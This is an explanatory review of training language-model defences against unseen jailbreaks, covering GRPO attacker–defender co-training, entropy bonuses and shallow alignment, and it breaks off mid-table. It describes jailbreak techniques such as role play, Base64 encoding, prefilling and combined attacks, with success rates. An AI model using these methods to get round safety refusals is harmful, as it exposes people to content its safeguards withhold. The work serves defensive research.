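# Entropy-Guided Exploration in Training Defences against Unseen Jailbreaks

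## Jailbreaks, defender training and entropy

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. One way to defend a model is to collect or generate jailbreaks, run them against it, and train it to refuse them. But attackers may use methods that the developers didn't think of. A model can learn to refuse a request disguised one way nearly every time and still answer the same request disguised another way. One proposed remedy is to encourage exploration during training by rewarding a model for variety, usually measured by entropy, as well as for success.

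Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that must never reveal the ending of a crime novel. One customer asks it to play the murderer's sister, who knows what happened. Another writes the question with every letter shifted one place along the alphabet, and a third claims to be a reviewer an hour from deadline. These prompts use role play, encoding and persuasion, and each belongs to a different attack family, which is a group of jailbreaks that share a method. A variant is a new member of a family, such as a prompt that uses the detective's landlady instead of the sister, or a new combination of families, such as a role play written in shifted letters. The defender is the model being protected, and the attacker is a second language model trained to write jailbreaks. If the bookshop trains its defender on role play and persuasion and then tests it on encoding, encoding is a held-out family, and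 resisting the encoded attacks counts as out-of-distribution robustness.

Defences vary in how well they handle jailbreak families left out of their training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier, which only labels prompts, on whole jailbreak types absent from its training. The more distinct a type's strategy, the less likely the classifier was to catch it, although differences in training set size explain part of the variation. By contrast, *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks among them. Adding human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised text strings to the training raised this only to 96.58%. Defences therefore don't always fail on unseen families, and only a test can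 show whether a given defence will.

"Unseen" can also mean different things. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) count an attack as seen if their list of known manipulations largely covers it. This differs from treating an attack as unseen because its family was left out of the training data.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one from them. These probabilities make up the model's policy and determine how likely any whole output is. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a judge (often another language model) gives each a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

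*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an attacker and a defender together, known as co-training. The attacker receives a harmful objective and writes a prompt, the defender answers, and a judge gives the answer a score $A$ between 0 and 1 for how far it fulfils the objective. The attacker's main reward is $A$ and the defender's is $1-A$. Bullwinkel and colleagues freeze one model while they update the other, then swap after a set number of steps. The defender also gets harmless requests and is rewarded for answering them helpfully, because otherwise it could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything.

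The update rule in their work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average of a group of outputs as the yardstick. One step runs like this:

1. Sample a group of outputs for a single prompt from the current policy. (*DeepSeekMath* used 64.)
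2. Score each output.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is that output's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lower it in outputs with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.
5. Limit the change. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a small fraction away from its value at sampling time.

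Take the bookshop's defender and one question in shifted letters. It produces four answers, of which one declines and three give away the murderer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 and three of −0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, whose square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the refusal and −0.58 for each of the others. (This is the population standard deviation, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' formula. Some software divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares, and then the advantages come out at 1.5 and −0.5.)

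When rewards are only 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 1.73 for one success in four and 7.9 for one in 64. Training therefore reinforces a rare success very strongly, but only if the sample contains one. If the defender refuses this question only 1% of the time, a group of four contains a refusal about 4% of the time and a group of 64 about 47% of the time.

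When none of the four responses is a refusal, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. The deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are then all zero, so each advantage is zero divided by zero, which implementations set to zero by convention. The same happens when all four responses are refusals and the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward-driven part of the objective then has zero gradient whatever the model's parameters are, so the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, discards such prompts and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. This avoids wasted updates, but for a defender it also discards the attacks that succeed every time, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

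Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran into both cases while training a defender in *CHASE*. Their model refused most plain harmful requests and complied with most disguised ones, so there was little contrast within groups. GRPO still raised its refusals of disguised requests from 0% to 48%, presumably by reinforcing occasional refusals. They then added supervised training on the defender's best refusals to make the behaviour consistent.

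Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to prompts on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It also removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce almost exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so when a judge gives graded marks, a meaningless difference of 0.01 can affect an update as strongly as the difference between refusing and complying.

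GRPO usually includes one more term, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's probability under a reference model, normally the starting model, and $\pi_\theta$ its probability under the model in training. The estimate is zero when the two agree. It is about 0.19 if training has doubled the token's probability and about 0.31 if training has halved it. A coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, sets its weight against the reward. The penalty helps to stop a model from drifting into text that scores well with the judge and is otherwise useless. But it also pulls towards what the model did before training,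 and in a group with equal rewards it is the only force left.

### Entropy, entropy bonuses and novelty rewards

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave information theory its measure of uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

in bits. Suppose an attacker has four methods and uses each a quarter of the time. Each contributes 0.25 × 2, and the entropy is 2 bits, the highest value that four outcomes allow. If it uses one method 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. With a single method all the time it is zero. (Training code mostly uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit: 2 bits are 1.39 nats.)

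An attacker's entropy depends heavily on the choice of outcomes. Researchers usually compute token entropy, which is the spread of probability over the next word, averaged along the output. Strategy diversity is the spread over methods of attack. An attacker that always uses role play, but with new characters and wording each time, can have high token entropy and no strategy diversity.

Left alone, reinforcement learning tends to drive entropy down until a model's outputs are nearly alike, which researchers call entropy collapse. The worked group gives some idea why: the update rewards whatever already succeeds, and nothing in it favours a second way of succeeding over more of the first. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, saw attackers settle on a few effective prompts and repeat them. They changed the attacker's objective to

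$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the instruction to the attacker, $x$ is the prompt it writes, and $y$ is the target model's answer. $R(y)$ measures how toxic the answer is. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, keeps the prompts close to natural language.

The third term is the entropy bonus. The quantity $-\log\pi(x\mid z)$ is large when the attacker was unlikely to write that prompt, and its average over the attacker's outputs is the policy's entropy. With natural logarithms, the bonus is $4.6\lambda_E$ for a prompt with probability 0.01 and $0.03\lambda_E$ for one with probability 0.97.

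The last term contains Hong and colleagues' two novelty rewards. One falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts. The other falls as the prompt gets closer in meaning to those earlier prompts. They measure this closeness by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty reward depends on which prompts the attacker has already tried. An attacker that chooses among the same four prompts with equal probability keeps its 2 bits of entropy, but its novelty reward shrinks with each repetition. Neither term depends on whether an attack works, and a string of random words can score well on both. The result therefore depends heavily on how the weights of these terms compare with the reward for success.

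### Where exploration can act

Developers can put these incentives in the attacker or in the defender, and they do different things there.

Exploration by the attacker changes the prompts that the defender trains on. If the bookshop's attacker discovers how to encode questions by shifting letters, encoded questions enter the training data and the defender can learn from them. But the defender might train on a thousand varied attacks and learn only some superficial feature that they happen to share.

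Exploration in the defender varies the model's own output while the set of prompts stays fixed. Pu and colleagues train a defender to write an analysis of each prompt before answering, naming manipulations that might hide a harmful request, such as word replacement or translation. Their variant of GRPO, called EG-GRPO, adds an entropy-based bonus when the analysis names a manipulation that isn't on their list of known ones. They hope that more varied analyses during training will help the defender with disguises missing from the training set. Varied output also makes groups with both good and bad answers more likely, and GRPO learns only from those groups. But because the prompts stay fixed, a defender trained only on role plays must handle encoded questions using what it learned from the role plays or already knew.

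### Measuring success and its cost

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. In practice, researchers often report the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects ASR in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has an ASR of about 60% with ninety attempts.

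The choice of judge can affect the measured ASR even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three models. The ASR was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers for refusal and content. Of 50 final answers they examined from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

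Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score to deal with answers of this kind. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The StrongREJECT score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

with $s$ for specificity and $c$ for convincingness. It runs from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and so does a rambling non-answer with the lowest marks on both scales. An answer with 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets 0.5.

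Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT score against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Matching refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of the attack methods correlated negatively with the human ranking. StrongREJECT overstated harm by 0.01, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A mean StrongREJECT score is not an ASR, since a mean of 0.3 can come from a few thoroughly harmful answers or from many weak ones.

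A defender that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so these figures mean little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the bookshop example, declining to say who wrote the novel would be over-refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues report benign compliance, the reverse of over-refusal, on sets of requests that look harmful but aren't.

How often a defender refuses harmless requests can depend heavily on which requests are tested. Markasserithodi and colleagues' defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, yet it refused more often than before on XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming wording, especially those involving fiction or role play. *AttentionSwitch*, trained on plain harmful requests, passed 98.52% of benign prompts but had an over-refusal rate of 10.32%. These two rates must come from different sets of prompts,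 and the second is more useful for judging how a defence affects users who make harmless but borderline requests.

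## Why defences trained on known attacks fail on new ones

Training a defender on a collection of jailbreaks lowers its average failure rate over that collection. Attackers can use jailbreaks outside it, and they can keep using whichever method works best. This gap in coverage is one reason defences fail on new attacks. Two others, mismatched generalisation and shallow alignment, concern what a defender learns from the attacks it does see.

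### Coverage

Let $L_f$ be the share of attacks from family $f$ that succeed against the defender, and $w_f$ that family's share of the training prompts. Training roughly reduces

$$\sum_f w_f L_f,$$

whereas a determined attacker's success rate is $\max_f L_f$, taken over every family the attacker can find. If a family never appears in training, its $w_f$ is zero and its failure rate has no effect on the sum.

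Suppose the bookshop trains its defender on role play and persuasion until only 2% of the prompts in each family get it to reveal the ending. Questions in shifted letters succeed 98% of the time, but the training set contains none, so the average failure rate on that set is still 2%. If the bookshop then tests the defender on 1,000 prompts, ten of them in shifted letters, the overall rate rises only to about 3% (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%), but a customer who discovers the letter shift will almost always get the ending.

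Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, found a similar contrast on a real model, Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried 28 jailbreak methods, some deliberately weakened for comparison, on 32 harmful requests. The methods' success rates average out at about 17%, and nearly half of the methods never worked, but for each request, at least one method succeeded.

Poor coverage doesn't guarantee failure, because what a defender learns from role-play attacks might also help against encoded questions. The other two explanations are reasons it often doesn't.

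### Mismatched generalisation

Developers first train a model on a huge and varied body of text, and it learns skills such as reading encodings, following instructions in many languages and producing unusual formats. Safety training uses far fewer prompts, mostly in ordinary prose. If a harmful request is encoded, the model may be able to read and follow it but not have learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation.

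If Wei and colleagues are right, an encoding should work as a jailbreak only on models that can read it. They compared two OpenAI models using Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 requests drew harmful answers from GPT-4 34% of the time and from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 3% of the time. Another 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outcomes were unclear, largely because it couldn't decode the request. A popular role-play prompt worked better on the weaker model, succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. GPT-4 was better at resisting role play, but its ability to read Base64 exposed it to an attack that rarely worked on the older model. This evidence is indirect, because the models also differ in their safety training, which the researchers couldn't inspect.

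The results for Claude v1.3 come closer to a test on held-out attack families, since there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. The role-play prompt that worked 75% of the time on GPT-4 failed on every request, but Base64 succeeded 38% of the time, and Base64 combined with three other techniques succeeded 84% of the time. These models date from 2023, so the rates don't describe current ones. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless request in the same role-play wrapping. This suggests that the model had learned to refuse the wrapping regardless of its content, which doesn't help against an attack that looks different.

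*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that jailbreak techniques that fail individually can succeed together, because the combined prompt differs more from anything in the safety training. Some of Wei and colleagues' results on Claude v1.3 fit this. Dictating the opening words of the answer never worked, and forbidding the usual phrases of refusal worked 16% of the time. Base64 alone worked 38% of the time, and adding the other two techniques raised that to 66%. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a developer who covers each technique separately still covers few of the prompts an attacker could build from them.

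Wei and colleagues also described a failure, which they called competing objectives, that better coverage may not fix. Developers train models to be helpful and to continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. Telling GPT-4 to start its reply with an eager opening succeeded on 22% of requests, but only on 6% when the opening was just "Hello!". A refusal is an unlikely continuation of an eager opening, so the model tends to comply. They argue that this conflict comes from what developers reward in training, and that more data or a larger model therefore won't remove it.

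### Shallow alignment

A defender can also learn to refuse in a way that depends on how its answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability of the answer is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

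Training can bring the probability of a full harmful answer close to zero just by making the model less likely to start one. The probability that the model continues a harmful answer once it has started can stay as high as it was before safety training.

Qi and colleagues first checked whether such a shortcut would work. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, and it produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced each answer to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A few words at the start are therefore nearly enough to make a model without safety training appear safe.

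Qi and colleagues then compared the base models with their safety-trained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. But when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, which is called prefilling, the model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time with forty tokens.

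Reinforcement learning doesn't readily correct this, because it scores only answers the defender itself produces. Once the defender opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. If one answer in a thousand opens badly, a group of 64 answers contains a bad opening only about 6% of the time. More varied attack prompts would give the defender more practice only if some of them made it start badly. In a footnote, Qi and colleagues mention the connection with exploration in reinforcement learning and leave it to future work.

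To fix this, they wrote the missing examples by hand. They fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they inserted up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway and refuse. They also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Prefilling attacks then succeeded between 2.8% and 4.5% of the time, which isn't surprising, since the training examples closely resembled them.

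The tests on two other kinds of attack are more informative because neither appeared in the fine-tuning data. The success rate of text strings that an optimiser had tuned to defeat the model fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. For attacks that change the settings controlling how the model samples its words, the rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% and from 84.3% to 1.0%. The repair therefore carried over to new attacks, though nearly a fifth of the optimised strings still worked. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

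Later work has found other ways to make refusals hold deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard training on pairs of better and worse answers with the same kind of training done in stages. On average over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of the answer, and was also more robust to prefilling.

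Deeper refusals should help most when the harm is visible in the answer as the model writes it, and may help less when the answer is disguised as well as the request. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, Base64 requests for a plain-text answer succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a Base64 answer.

### Measurements on unfamiliar attacks

Pu and colleagues tested several existing defences on the three attacks they count as seen and the four they count as unseen. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for three of these defences on Qwen2.5-7B, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. R2D and STAIR train a model to reason about safety before it answers, and SafeDecoding shifts the model's token probabilities towards safe answers as it writes.

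| Attack | Label | No defence | R2D | SafeDecoding | STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | seen | 29.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| ReNeLLM (rewording and nested scenarios) | seen | 93.9 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 56.3 |
| CodeAttack (code completion) | seen | 78.7 | 12.2 | 5.1 | 42.8 |
| FunctionAttack (function calls) | unseen | 88.3 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 44.3 |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | unseen | 94.4 | 32.5 | 10.5 | 52.9 |
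| SeqAR (a series of invented characters) | unseen | 93.2 | 27.6 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| QueryAttack (query languages) | unseen | 91.1 | 38.0 | 9.2 | 48.2 |

R2D has the clearest gap between seen and unseen attacks. Part of it could come from differences in attack strength, since PAIR is weak even against an undefended model. But dividing R2D's attack success rates by the undefended model's still leaves 7% to 16% for seen attacks and 21% to 42% for unseen ones. SafeDecoding has only a small gap. STAIR has none once PAIR is excluded, because it lets through about half of the other attacks, both seen and unseen.

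However, Pu and colleagues based the labels on their own list of manipulations and used them for the other defences too, so the labels don't show what R2D trained on. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced R2D, lists two sources of training prompts: Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests. R2D may therefore have trained on none of the seven attacks. The labels are also only a rough guide to the attacks' age, since Pu and colleagues describe the unseen attacks as published in 2025 but date one of them, FlipAttack, to 2024 in their bibliography.

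If all seven attacks were new to R2D, its gap can't come from having seen some of them. Mismatched generalisation may explain part of the gap, since function calls, reversed text and query languages are all far from ordinary prose. It doesn't explain all of it, because SeqAR is a form of role play and still got through more than twice as often as CodeAttack.

Experiments that leave something out of training are easier to interpret. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in documents or emails, and harmless text. Fomin first tested the classifiers in the usual way, on prompts held back at random from all the datasets, then removed one whole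 dataset at a time from training and tested on that.

The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for individual datasets were erratic. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier detected 98.9% of one set of attacks planted in the output of software tools, but with Qwen-3.5-2B it detected none, although neither version had been trained on that set.

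A classifier can do well in the usual test by learning to recognise which dataset an example came from. Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so the source often reveals the label. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like such shortcuts, AUC changed by only 0.1 point, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing the directions that identify a dataset, changed performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

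Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out, because the two datasets in it resemble each other. For jailbreaks, it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. One jailbreak dataset consists largely of role play and the other of multilingual prompts, so training on one evidently did little to improve accuracy on the other, even though both are labelled jailbreaks.

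Other leave-one-out tests have gone much better. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* left out each of five jailbreak types in turn. Its classifier caught 92% of prompts that appeal to ethics, 96% of role plays and 96% to 100% of three types that claim special privileges. It caught 98.3% of prompts from types it had trained on. The three privilege types are similar, so leaving one out still left two like it in training. Another classifier, just over 80% accurate, also assigned many of the type labels, so some prompts of the held-out type probably stayed in the training set.

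*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result, with a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms when each of four attack families was left out of training in turn. These attacks all try to extract a model's hidden instructions, so a detector can look for that goal whatever the method, whereas jailbreaks can ask for any kind of harmful content.

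These experiments concern classifiers. Pu and colleagues studied models that must themselves answer or refuse, training on two or three of five attack methods and testing on the rest. Similarity seems to have mattered here too. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against the methods left out, while training on PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. They suggest that the first pair teaches manipulations, such as nesting a request inside a scenario, that resemble those in FunctionAttack. Leaving an attack family out of training therefore matters less when a similar family is included, and a held-out result means little without knowing how similar the closest training family was.

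### Defences that act on internal representations

Some defences try to avoid relying on a list of attacks by working on the model's hidden states. The reasoning is that attacks can disguise a request in endless ways, but a harmful answer has to contain the harmful content. The circuit breakers method trains the model so that starting to produce harmful content disrupts its hidden states. Latent adversarial training applies the most damaging changes to the hidden states during training and teaches the model to behave safely despite them. Both methods still need examples of harmful content, but in principle neither depends on which prompt led to it.

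Some evidence suggests that a model's hidden states contain usable signs of harm even when the model is well into a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn into the middle of its answers. At these markers, the hidden states for harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answer went on. They were much harder to tell apart at the answer's ordinary words.

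Changing a model's hidden states can also make it less useful, which Pan, Tian and colleagues (2025) treat as the central difficulty in *AGD*. They argue that changing hidden states while a model is writing can protect it against unfamiliar attacks, because the change adapts to each input, but also disrupts the computation behind ordinary answers. Their defence finds the attention heads that are worst at separating helpful from harmless answers. Two small networks then adjust those heads, one favouring helpfulness and the other harmlessness, until neither can improve its own result alone. They report better safety than every defence they compared it with, on three models and four attacks. The defence still needs a dataset of helpful and harmless answers to choose and adjust the heads.

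Fomin's results are a reason for doubt, because those classifiers also read hidden states and still did much worse on datasets missing from training. Their failure shows that hidden states can carry surface features of the training data. It doesn't show that circuit breakers or latent adversarial training would fail too, because the classifiers only label prompts and don't change the model.

Detection also depends on where a defence reads the hidden states. When Fomin moved the reading point from the end of the user's message to the markers that open the model's turn, detection of one held-out set of harmful requests rose from 42.8% to 65.0%. The same move cut detection of a set of attacks hidden in emails from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer who chose the reading point using only the harmful requests would have made the defence much worse against the email attacks.

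## What theory says an entropy bonus can and cannot do

The entropy bonus that Hong and colleagues gave their attacker is an instance of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A policy of this kind maximises its expected reward plus a coefficient $\alpha$ times its entropy. For a single choice among options with rewards $r_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the objective is

$$\sum_i p_i r_i+\alpha H(p),$$

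with the entropy in nats. At the best policy, $r_i-\alpha\ln p_i$ is the same for every option, because otherwise moving a little probability from one option to another would raise the total. This gives

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

Suppose the bookshop's attacker has three strategies. Role play gets the defender to reveal the ending 60% of the time, persuasion 50% and encoding 10%. The best policy then depends on $\alpha$ as follows.

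| $\alpha$ | Role play | Persuasion | Encoding | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 0.004% | 59% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Varying its strategies lowers the attacker's success rate, and $\alpha$ sets how much success it gives up for variety. A weaker strategy keeps a useful share of the prompts only if $\alpha$ is roughly as large as the gap in success rates. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the attacker still uses persuasion but encodes only about one prompt in 25,000, so a defender training on its output would almost never see an encoded prompt.

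### Why training on reward alone narrows a policy

With $\alpha$ at zero, the objective is a weighted average of the three success rates, so it is highest when the attacker uses only the most successful strategy. Training reaches that point in stages. If the attacker starts with a third of its prompts in each strategy, its average success is 40%. Role play and persuasion both beat that, so their advantages are positive on average and their shares grow. By the time the mix is 60% role play, 35% persuasion and 5% encoding, the average is 54%. Persuasion still works half the time, but that is now below average, so training starts to suppress it.

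Two equally good strategies may not both survive training. If one does better by chance in a few groups, training reinforces it and it appears more often in the next groups. *ENVS* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer interfaces, describes this narrowing as compounding, because each update samples from a policy that the previous update already narrowed.

The standard account of entropy collapse in language models comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Before a model assigns probabilities to tokens, it gives each one a score called a logit. For a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits, the change in entropy is approximately

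$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}(\log p,\Delta z).$$

Policy-gradient methods change the logits according to the advantages, so entropy falls when the tokens the model already favours also have higher advantages. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy fell steadily.

The formula also allows entropy to rise. Suppose an attacker uses role play 97% of the time, which the defender has learned to refuse, and uses encoded prompts, which succeed, the other 3%. Reinforcing the encoded prompts raises entropy until the two strategies are equally common, then lowers it again. This example shows that online policy gradients can raise entropy without an explicit bonus, although *ENVS* concludes from Cui and colleagues' result that they can't. But the attacker has to sample an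 encoded prompt before it can be reinforced, which a collapsed attacker rarely does.

Across many runs without any control on entropy, Cui and colleagues also fitted a relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

On this curve, a model trades entropy for performance, which peaks at $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. Reducing entropy from 1 nat to 0.1 yields 94% of the improvement available between 1 nat and zero. To slow the loss of entropy, the method limits updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, this method outperformed GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

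It's less clear that low entropy itself causes the plateau. The fitted curve describes runs in which nobody intervened, so it doesn't show what raising entropy would do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which performance improved when researchers deliberately minimised entropy, and treats the causal link as an open question. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists other parts of the training set-up that influence entropy, including the clipping threshold, the reuse of older samples and the diversity of the training data.

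All of this work concerns reasoning tasks. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem in training an attacker model, which in this case learns to plant malicious instructions in documents. Nearly every attempt against a strong defence fails, so GRPO reinforces the particular wording of the few that succeed, and the policy narrows before it has found a strategy that works broadly.

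GRPO's usual KL penalty might seem to prevent this already, since it contains an entropy term:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term, the cross-entropy, is large for outputs that are unlikely under the starting model. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ in place of the bonus, each strategy's share is proportional to its share in the starting model times $e^{r_i/\beta}$. If the starting model's outputs are 90% role play, 9.9% persuasion and 0.1% encoding, a penalty of weight 0.5 gives persuasion 8% and encoding 0.04%. An entropy bonus of the same weight gives persuasion 37%. The penalty preserves the starting model's variety, which doesn't help with strategies that model rarely used.

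### The robustness theorem and unseen jailbreaks

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximum-entropy training protects a policy against certain changes made after training. In one simulation, they trained policies to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with standard reinforcement learning had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got round it.

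Their first theorem covers changes of reward. An adversary looks at the policy and then changes the rewards, within a budget that stops it from cutting them too far. The worst average reward it can inflict equals the maximum-entropy objective. For a single choice among $n$ options, with a budget that includes the original rewards, the result is

$$\min_{\tilde r}\sum_i p_i\tilde r_i=\sum_i p_i r_i+\alpha H(p)-\alpha\ln n,$$

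where the new rewards $\tilde r_i$ must satisfy $\frac1n\sum_i e^{(r_i-\tilde r_i)/\alpha}\le 1$. (Eysenbach and Levine set $\alpha$ to 1. Keeping it in only rescales the rewards.) Take the three strategies with $\alpha$ at 0.5. An attacker that always uses role play has an average reward of 0.6, and the adversary can bring it down to about 0.05. The 46/37/17 mix starts lower, at 0.48, but the adversary can't push it below 0.44.

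This is relevant to the attacker because a defender that learns to refuse role play reduces the attacker's reward for it. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a varied attacker to remain useful as long as the defender's changes stay within the budget. It doesn't show that a defender trained on that attacker's prompts will resist new attacks.

The second theorem covers changes of dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to an action. Here the guarantee holds for a policy trained on a different, pessimistic reward, which over $T$ steps is

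$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r+H[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. Such a policy has a guaranteed minimum return on the original reward $r$ under every set of dynamics close enough to the training ones. The size of that range is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a larger coefficient gives more protection. In the simulations only large coefficients helped much, and only up to a point. On a task of inserting a peg into a hole, an adversary could move the hole by 2 cm and the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded where the standard one didn't. With larger shifts both failed.

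Whether any of this covers a new jailbreak family depends on which part of the defender's problem the family changes.

| Part of the problem | For a defender | Changed by a new family? |
|---|---|---|
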